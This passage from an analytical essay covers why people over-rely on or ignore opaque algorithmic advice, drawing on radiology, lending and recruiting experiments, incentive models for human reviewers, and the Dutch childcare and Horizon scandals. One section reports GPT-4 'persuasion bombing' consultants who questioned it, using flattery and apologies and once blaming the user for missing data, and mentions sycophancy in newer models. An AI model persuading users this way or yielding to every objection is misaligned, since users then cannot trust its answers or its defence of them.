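Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people revised their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving a number as advice. The experimenters told some participants that the number came from an algorithm and others that the same number came from people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did,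 and were less accurate as a result.

The two studies probably conflict in large part because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it err, whereas Logg's participants saw no errors. People may start out with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they first see a mistake. Neither team let participants examine how the algorithm worked, so opacity can't explain why the results differed.

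Later research has added other conditions. People resist algorithms more when the algorithm decides by itself than when it only advises, and more when the task seems to need empathy or moral judgement. Romeo and Conti add the user's knowledge of AI, professional experience and the effort of checking. They also cite a 2021 finding by Lu and Yin that people who are confident in their own judgement, but have little idea how a model works, may over-rely on models that reinforce their biases and under-rely on models that could correct them. In the benefits office, a caseworker suspicious of anyone who has recently moved house would think highly of a score that penalises moving.

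Romeo and Conti included only studies on automation bias or over-reliance, so they were less likely to include experiments in which people mostly ignored the machine. They also excluded qualitative research, the source of the best-documented case of people ignoring an opaque system.

### Radiologists who set the tool aside

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes ten months and more than 500 hours of observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Three departments there used neural networks: one to find possible lung cancers on CT scans, one to find breast cancers on mammograms, and one to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. Each tool had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, but none gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion first, then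 opened the tool's result, and the two disagreed in most of the cases the researchers watched.

Two of the three departments studied mostly ignored the results from their opaque AI tools, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to a system because they cannot inspect it. Breast radiologists typically saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. When the tool marked an area they had already judged normal, they glanced at it and moved on, which one radiologist called "blowing it off".

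The radiologists who assessed bone age had considered the task easy until they began using the AI tool. They compared a child's X-ray with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age, and reported the closest year. The tool gave results such as 11 years 8 months. The radiologists could not see how it could be so exact, or whether it used the wrist bones, which some of them gave little weight. They checked the X-ray against the textbook again, learned nothing new, and usually kept their first answer.

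The lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses. When the tool marked a spot they had missed, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, adjusted the contrast and looked up older scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the software. They could check whether there was a nodule at the marked spot, even though they never found out why the software had marked it.

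All three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity doesn't explain why only the lung team used its tool. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the lung team had more to gain, since nodules are easy to miss and the tool found some. The breast team was under extreme time pressure. The lung team also had hundreds of images to search, while a hand X-ray is a single picture. With only three departments in one hospital, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most.

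It is also unclear whether ignoring the tools was a mistake, because the study had no long-term records of what happened to the patients. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area the software had left unmarked, and a week later a colleague judged it benign. The software may have been right and the extra test needless. But radiologists may also be right to ignore software that keeps flagging harmless scars. The study shows that reliance on the tools was low, but without knowing whether their advice was good, we can't tell if it was too low.

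Unlike the caseworker, these radiologists had their own opinion before they saw the AI's output and expected to answer for the diagnosis, which probably protected them from deferring. "At the end of the day, you're still responsible," one told the researchers. Yet even in radiology, both too much and too little trust in AI now seem to be problems. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

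### How opacity can still lead to over-reliance

The lung radiologists could check a mark because they could see the evidence and knew how to read it. When people lack the evidence or the skill to read it, opacity can lead to over-reliance in several ways, some much better supported than others.

When a system gives no reasons for a recommendation, people have no specific step to dispute. A caseworker whose screen read "investigate: tenancy agreement unsigned" could open the agreement and see the signature, but a score of 83 gives her nothing to look up. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues on similar grounds that medical AI should let doctors see how it arrives at a recommendation, so that they can decide whether to keep or change their own view. An experiment gives this philosophical argument some support. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan found that people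 acting as loan officers overrode an AI's recommendation more often when an explanation revealed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. However, the bone-age radiologists kept their own answers even though they saw no reasons either, so missing reasons probably lead people to defer mainly when they don't already have a firm opinion.

There is stronger evidence that people defer because checking is difficult. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that people are more likely to trust an automated system too much when its work is harder to verify, and that mental overload is the main thing that stops them verifying it. Yet the overloaded breast radiologists ignored their tool. People who are too overloaded to check probably take whichever answer requires the least effort. For the radiologists, this was the diagnosis they had already made, but for a caseworker who sees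 the score as soon as the file opens, it is the recommendation on the screen.

Early successes can also mislead people. Someone who doesn't know that a fraud score relies on payslips may trust its flag on a self-employed plumber, who has none, because its previous fifty flags on employees were right, without realising that the plumber is a different kind of case. There is decent evidence that success reduces checking. When Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality in a 2022 experiment, those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one.

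The evidence that people carry their confidence in a system over to different kinds of cases is weaker. The Harvard Business School AI Institute (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work with or without GPT-4, a language model. Consultants who used GPT-4 were less likely to reach the right answer on a business case chosen because the model handled it badly. This fits the idea that a tool's general usefulness hides its weaknesses. But the experimenters didn't vary how much earlier success the consultants had with GPT-4, so the trial can't show that this success caused the errors.

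People may mistake numerical precision for accuracy. Psychologists have found that people take a precise estimate from another person as a sign of confidence, and a caseworker might likewise suppose that a claim scoring 83 is meaningfully worse than one scoring 79. But the bone-age tool made radiologists suspicious by giving results in months, because they knew that their method could tell years apart but not months. This is a guess, but precision may impress only people who don't know how exact an answer the data allow, which would include most caseworkers.

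Finally, people may check less if they feel that a mistake would not be theirs. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the researchers framed the AI as an employee. The responsibility they assigned to individuals for errors fell by 9 percentage points, while the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8. This is good evidence that responsibility can shift, but the researchers varied what the system was called, not how much of it managers could see. Responsibility can also make people reluctant to rely on a system. Some people avoid algorithms because software can't share the blame, and the radiologists were wary because they felt they would have to answer for the diagnosis. Opacity might make the excuse "the system flagged it" easier to use, since nobody can show that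 the caseworker should have known better, but none of these studies tested that.

### Choosing not to know

Chan's experiment shows that people sometimes prefer not to see inside a system. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private American lender. The recruits considered pairs of unemployed applicants, each asking for $10,000 for living expenses. In each pair, an AI estimated one applicant's chance of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer applicant, or override it and fund both. The loans were real, and any response the lender drew at random determined who got the money.

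Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same interest as the lender. The plan that Chan registered beforehand, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), added several variations:

- Some participants always saw an explanation of the AI's prediction, some never did, and some could choose.
- Of those who could choose, some got a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some a hint that it might use demographic ones, and some no hint.
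- In one version, borrowers differed in whether their phone number was odd or even, where the main version showed different races and genders.
- A quarter of participants also chose whether to see the prediction itself.

The fullest explanation used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. It showed how much each fact about the borrower, including race and gender, had added to the predicted risk.

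Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants asked for the risk scores, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap in avoidance was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to fairness. It nearly disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender, and shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

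So these people were avoiding one particular discovery, not extra information in general. Learning that the AI had marked a borrower down for being Black or a woman would have forced them to choose between their bonus and their conscience. Economists call this avoidance wilful ignorance.

When the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. Altiorem gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 26%, so most people still followed the AI. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not explain the shift. They avoided learning that the prediction might be discriminatory. Chan describes the AI's recommendation as the profitable one, so following it was not over-reliance in the sense of accepting a wrong prediction.

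Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. In another part of the experiment, participants could give up a little money to reduce someone's bonus. They imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the recommendation.

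Users can choose to leave a system opaque. In Chan's experiment, more than half of the people offered an explanation did not ask for it. The bonus had a moderate effect, and the sums were tiny compared with what a bank pays its staff, so 8.8 points is a poor guide to what would happen in a real loan department. But the direction of the effect should worry any organisation that buys an explainable system and assumes its staff will read the explanations. Organisations can also leave a system opaque without any evident motive. Lebovitz and colleagues found in published papers a method for highlighting the parts of an X-ray that mattered most to the bone-age algorithm. The hospital had not installed it, and its radiologists kept asking each other whether the tool was analysing the wrist.

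Participants in Chan's second experiment faced no conflict with conscience but still undervalued explanations. They had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI labelled the loan high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation that showed whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional certificate.

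News of the certificate makes the explanation more valuable. If the gap caused the label, the participant should discount the label, because the AI has treated two years of study like two years of unemployment. If something else caused it, the certificate is no reason to discount it. Without the explanation, the participant can't tell which is true. Yet the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they heard about the certificate. It rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial took them through the two possibilities.

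People seem to have felt less need to know about the software when they knew more about the borrower. A caseworker who knows why a claimant moved three times in a year could make the same mistake of thinking that this knowledge is enough, when it is what would make an explanation of the score useful. The evidence is mixed on whether explanations improve decisions once people read them.

### Asking the system to justify itself

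Unlike a fraud score, a language model can answer questions, and it will supply as many reasons as the user asks for. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines what happens when professionals question a model to check its work. In the study, BCG consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

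When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data. The researchers called this pattern "persuasion bombing".

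Unlike people who see only a recommendation, the consultants had many steps they could dispute. But the model generated each step in response to their doubts, and when they refuted one argument, it produced another. These arguments may have had nothing to do with how the model reached its recommendation.

Hila Lifshitz, who worked on both this study and the radiology one, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". The reported evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. It concerns what GPT-4 wrote, and Walsh doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of it. The study's size is also unclear, since Walsh counts 72 consultants and Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, counts 244. The 72 may be those who challenged the model, because Walsh describes them as consultants who tried to validate its output.

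The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) also objected that the model dates from 2023, and doubted that the business case has a single correct answer. If it doesn't, a model that defends its recommendation may be doing no worse than a student who argues with a professor. The model's age is the more serious objection, because newer models may fail in the opposite way. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models change their position when a user argues with them over several turns, and found a trend in newer models towards sycophancy, or readiness to agree with the user.

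Checking an answer by challenging the model would be no safer if the model were more agreeable. Whether a model defends every answer or gives way to every objection, its response is no evidence of whether the answer was right. Randazzo et al. advise users to check facts outside the chat, much as the lung radiologists did when they went back to the scan. For the consultants, that would have meant going back to the company's figures.

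## How organisations discourage checking

A caseworker may doubt a fraud score but accept it anyway because disagreeing is more trouble than agreeing. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the office relies on the software far more than its staff trust it. Forms, targets and pay can lead to this by discouraging checks, even if no manager forbids them.

### The price of an override

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend action on migrants' cases, including deportations and bail conditions. The campaign group Privacy International, which has seen the training materials, reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. Lawyers for some of the migrants told the group that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. Privacy International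 complained to the data protection regulator in August 2025, as it describes in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Both accounts may be accurate, since an office can encourage overrides in its user guide and still make them more work. Neither side gives acceptance rates, so this is evidence of a lopsided incentive but not of its effect. The Home Office also says IPIC applies business rules and is not trained, so the incentive doesn't depend on complex software.

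Even a little extra work per override adds up. Suppose the benefits office allows four minutes per file and asks for a written justification that takes ten minutes for each override. A caseworker who overrides the score five times in a day loses 50 minutes and finishes about a dozen fewer files than a colleague who accepts every score.

Requiring staff to justify overrides discourages careless ones and leaves a record for a later appeal, but staff who accept a recommendation do not have to explain why. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that high-stakes systems ask for a justification in the human operator's own words. If the benefits office also asked for one on a random tenth of acceptances, staff could no longer count on avoiding the question by agreeing.

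### Speed, sales claims and lost skills

A target for speed can discourage overrides without mentioning the software. The evidence is mostly indirect. Time pressure led the breast radiologists to skip their AI tool, not to obey it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a clearer case at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where managers had workers test valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved time and money. Two days before the plant's partial meltdown in 1979, someone left valves shut after a routine test, and the control room had no indicator that would have shown it.

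Vishnoi (2026) offers a theoretical reason to worry about even modest pressure. In this model, a rational worker decides how much AI output to verify, and her employer judges the results but does not share the effort. Two caseworkers with nearly the same skill at verifying can then behave very differently, with one checking carefully and the other hardly at all. A slightly higher daily quota might therefore lead many people to stop checking at the same time, though this prediction comes from theory rather than observation.

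Buyers often start with too much confidence in a product because most of what they know about it comes from the seller, as with Epic's first sepsis model. Aviation has a longer history of overconfident claims. When Airbus introduced the A320, the first airliner with fully computerised flight controls, an expert told a newspaper that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

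Official certification can also leave untested whether people can catch a system's errors. Elish explains that American regulators certify an autopilot as software, which counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certifies that pilots can take over in that time. Similarly, a benefits office with a certificate for its fraud software would not know whether its caseworkers can catch the errors. The MASAI trial was more informative because it tested the radiologists and the software together.

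Staff may also lose the skills they need to disagree. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases, and that people lose skills they no longer practise. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The aircraft then stalled. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, but one of the two junior pilots kept raising it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the systems.

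Lack of practice was probably not the only cause. The stall warning stopped when the angle of the wings became too extreme for the computer to accept, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to make matters worse. One crash can't show how much each factor contributed. But if an office's caseworkers no longer assess income by hand, they'll find it harder to notice a bad score, and the office will have nobody to take over if it wants to drop the software. Kasneci and Kasneci describe organisations that keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinise recommendations, though they argue this without new data.

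### The moral crumple zone

American news coverage of Flight 447 focused on the pilots. Reports left out, or mentioned only further down, that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. Elish calls people in the pilots' position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, often after having little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

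She finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island. The operators did make the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but they had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators and inferred it from another tank that stayed full. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and charges against the driver were possible. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

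Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless or that operators are always scapegoated. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrongly frozen rent payments would also come to light slowly, so a benefits office may be less prone to scapegoating than an airline. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common scapegoating is.

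The threat of blame affects managers and caseworkers differently. A manager who expects the caseworker to take the blame has less reason to pay for better checking. The caseworker may become more careful, like the radiologists who expected to answer for their diagnoses. But agreeing with the software is her safest choice if her office punishes people who wrongly override it and forgives those who wrongly follow it.

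### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, identified a difficulty for employers who want careful checking and are willing to pay for it. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox. As the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises it, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

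In their model, the AI errs on a case with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0, which means accepting whatever is on the screen, and 1, which means checking so thoroughly that no error escapes. Effort costs her *c*(*e*), and if the AI has erred, she catches the mistake with probability *q*(*e*). The final decision is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so it is right with probability

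1 − *p* + *p* × *q*(*e*).

If the employer pays her a reward *R* for each correct decision and can't observe her effort, she'll add effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earns her:

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here *q*′ and *c*′ are the rates at which catching errors and cost rise with effort. The *p* on the left weakens her incentive to check, because her effort changes her pay only when the AI has made a mistake. In every other case she earns the reward even if she does nothing.

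For example, let *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*² dollars. The condition becomes *R* × *p* = 2*e*, so keeping effort at one half requires a reward of 1/*p* dollars.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct case | Average pay per case | Pay per AI error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $9.50 | $190 |
| 1% | $100 | $99.50 | $19,900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $999.50 | $1,999,000 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 25 cents a case. At an error rate of 0.1%, she would earn an average of $999.00 a case by accepting everything and $999.50 by making the effort, so she would be paid almost entirely for the AI's work. If the employer kept the reward at $10, she would cut her effort from 0.5 to 0.005.

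Yin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any cost and detection curves of the usual shape. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer cares only about her average earnings, sustaining a given level of effort requires an expected payment of at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant set by that level of effort. Checking only a random sample of her decisions doesn't help.

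More elaborate pay rules, such as bonuses that rise steeply near perfect accuracy, do better. Yin and colleagues prove a weaker bound for these rules. If the reviewer cares only about average earnings, expected pay must be at least *C* × log(1/*p*). This bound also grows without limit as the error rate *p* falls, but much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the first bound grows a hundredfold and the second threefold.

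The proof of the second bound assumes a single pay rule for every error rate. An office that knows its error rate can sometimes do better. At 0.1%, it could pay the reviewer about $1,650 for each batch of 1,000 cases with no mistakes, and nothing otherwise. Under the same formulas, the reviewer would again choose an effort of one half and win the bonus about 61% of the time, so the average cost would be roughly $1 a case. But the office would have to establish the right answer in all 1,000 cases, and few people would want their pay to depend on an all-or-nothing bonus.

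The model also assumes that pay cannot be negative. If the office could fine the reviewer $1,000 for each missed error, she would make the same effort at an error rate of 0.1%, and her fines would average only 50 cents a case. Few caseworkers could afford a $1,000 fine, but the threat of dismissal or public blame works in much the same way. This may be one reason organisations find it convenient to hold the last person to sign responsible. Such threats motivate the reviewer only if missed errors come to light.

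Few caseworkers earn a reward for each correct decision, but promotions and appraisals that depend on accuracy have the same weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) find a related effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay her more to keep her from shirking.

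Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational organisation might delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already reached the last conclusion with a different model, in which an employee works to find out which project is best. That work is worth less the more often the AI finds a good project anyway. An employer may then prefer a weaker AI, or even one biased against the employee's interests, but only if effort falls steeply enough to outweigh the benefit of better advice.

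Bastani and Cachon also see value in systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the fraud software errs on 1% of claims, and all its errors are on claims from the tenth of claimants who have two employers. If caseworkers know this, they can check only those claims, where the error rate is 10%. Reviewing 1,000 claims in the example above would then cost $950 instead of $99,500. If the software is so opaque that nobody can tell where it is weak, the office has to pay for vigilance on every file.

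### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a random share *ρ* of cases, where the right answer is already known, and pays a bonus *b* for each planted error the reviewer corrects. Organisations also use such seeded errors to audit reviewers, but here they serve to make effort pay. The reviewer doesn't know which cases are seeded, so she chooses her effort by

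*ρ* × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

If the office seeds 5% of cases and pays $20 for each catch, the same formulas as before give 0.05 × 20 = 2*e*, so effort stays at one half. The reviewer catches half the seeded errors, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $20 = $0.50 a case. These results are the same whether the AI errs once in ten cases or once in a million, because its error rate is no longer part of the condition that sets her effort. The office must also pay basic wages, cover the cost of preparing the seeded cases, and stop any planted error she misses from reaching a claimant.

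Yin and colleagues tried the scheme with data from an election survey and a protein study. It cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% and 70%, respectively. But the reviewers were simulated and followed the formulas exactly, so these results don't show how people would respond.

Real reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, because a forced error may look different from the AI's natural mistakes and colleagues tell each other what they notice. Caseworkers who can spot the seeded files can collect the bonus and leave the other files unchecked. An employer that can't alter the AI's output can instead add real cases that the AI is known to get wrong. These would look more natural, but Yin and colleagues warn that they may distort the mix of cases.

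A more basic problem is that the reviewer in the model never overrides a correct recommendation. Real caseworkers do, and this pay scheme could encourage it. When the only choices are "pay" and "investigate", a caseworker who reversed every recommendation without opening a file would correct every seeded error and earn an average of $1 a case, twice as much as the honest reviewer. The office would soon notice this, but it might not notice someone who reversed a few too many. It would therefore also need to penalise wrong overrides, using cases where it knows the AI was right.

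Seeding may also lead caseworkers to distrust a system that is nearly always right. If the AI errs in 0.1% of cases and the office plants errors in 5%, caseworkers will see about 50 planted errors for every real one.

The model leaves out professional pride, and some people care about doing a job well. In *But I Like Doing This!*, Gans studies workers who choose to spend unpaid time on tasks they enjoy. Whether pride solves the contracting problem depends on what people are proud of. A caseworker's satisfaction from catching errors fades as errors become rare, just as the reward does, but pride in reading every file properly doesn't depend on *p*. The Wharton summary provides no measurements to support its claim that professional norms can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

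Finally, the reviewer in the model knows how often the AI errs and decides how much to check on that basis. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers workers who misjudge what the AI can do, which changes where they put their effort. A caseworker who underestimates the software will check more than the model predicts. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people respond to better AI by checking less.

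### An experiment with recruiters

The best-known test is Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment with 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua asked each recruiter to judge 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured this ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received their normal hourly rate, $40.25 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

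Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters a near-perfect AI, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those who had one how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI |
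|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | – | about 75% | about 85% |
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | about 75.4% | about 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | about 30 | about 19 |

Recruiters with the worse AI made slightly better decisions, but the difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored the decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence. The group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy figures. The article still cites the study as a 2022 working paper.

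The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent nine or ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI. Those with the good AI spent only about a second and a half less than those with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So it is not clear that the good AI made recruiters less attentive. The experiment shows more convincingly that people work longer when they believe their tool is weaker. Recruiters with the bad AI did not open significantly more sections of each application, so it is unclear what they did with the extra time.

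Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as in percentages. Recruiters read that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected them more than the numbers did. If so, an office could change how hard its staff check by describing the same software differently, and a vendor's enthusiastic brochure could do harm long after the sale. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

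Dell'Acqua also notes that recruiters with the good AI were right about 74% of the time, when following it every time would have given 85%, so they interfered too much on this task. The formal model behind his experiment assumed that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer, which meant more checking could only help, but recruiters working without AI were wrong on more than a quarter of applications. Paying people to check makes sense only if they have information the system lacks, as the caseworker may after talking to the claimant.

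The experiment also compared error rates of 15% and 25%, both far above the rates at which the contracting problem becomes severe. The experiment lasted about an hour, too short for anyone's skills to fade.

Later evidence suggests that the loss of effort can be small. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate. The study measured effort directly, though not in a workplace. Participants tried less hard when the AI's confidence was high, but this made their own information only slightly less precise, and the more informative estimate more than made up for the loss. Hiding the AI's confidence to keep people alert would therefore have made their decisions worse.

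When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They judged the AI's information about correctly but gave too much weight to their own. Accuracy was highest when the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people handled the uncertain ones, where there were more errors to find. The participants worked with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, the best division of labour would be barely more accurate than leaving every case to the AI.

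## Four institutional failures and the part opacity played

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study worked for about an hour, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Public institutions have acted on wrong computer outputs for years, and inquiries and courts have reconstructed some of these failures in enough detail to show who knew what. Dutch officials relied on a risk model, the British Post Office on accounting software, and the Australian government on a simple calculation. In 2026 American missiles hit a school during a campaign planned with an AI-enabled targeting system. The system's part in the mistake is still disputed.

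These cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often opaque systems cause harm. But they can be used to test the theory that opacity is to blame, by asking whether officials would have acted differently if they had been able to see exactly how the system worked.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax administration pays in advance. From 2013 the administration used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told these officials why an application had scored highly. Like the caseworker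 looking at a score of 83, they had to check a family's paperwork without knowing what might be wrong with it.

One input to the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and the following year it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. In 2021 the newspaper *Trouw* reported that a low income also raised the score. Anyone with access to the list of inputs could read them, so complexity did not hide them from the administration. The officials who reviewed the flagged files and the parents they investigated did not have access to the list.

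The model only influenced whom officials would check. The law, or at least the way the administration and the courts read it, made a check ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €500 of her own contribution would owe €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the administration could set proportionate repayments.

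Officials also discriminated without using the model. The Data Protection Authority found that they had searched for applicants by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. The case that exposed the scandal began with suspicions about a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families, many with a migrant background, before establishing whether any particular family had done anything wrong. The team picked them because they used the agency, not because of their risk scores.

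In March 2017 one of the administration's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, told her superiors that it had treated these families wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman said much the same in public that August. Managers had reasons to discount both warnings. Politicians had demanded a tougher line on fraud after it emerged in 2013 that gangs had claimed allowances in the names of Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands. Every victory in court also seemed to confirm that the law left them no choice. Officials had already labelled the parents who complained as suspected fraudsters, which made their protests easy to dismiss.

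A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned a month later. Tens of thousands of parents had suffered. Many faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their jobs or homes.

The repayment law explains most of the severity of the harm, and the model helps explain who suffered it. If officials had drawn applications by lot instead of using the model, the parents they picked would still have owed a full year's allowance over a missing receipt, though fewer of them would have been foreign or poor. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, the model would have sent officials to the same families, but many would have owed hundreds of euros rather than thousands. Showing the model's reasons on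 the screen might have helped, because an official who read "not a Dutch citizen" could have objected. But it is doubtful how many would have, since some of their colleagues were already searching by nationality on purpose.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which introduced it across its branches from 1999. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, Horizon showed a shortfall. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, were liable under their contracts for losses they had caused through carelessness or error. In practice the Post Office made them repay shortfalls whatever the cause, and prosecuted many of them. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according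 to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

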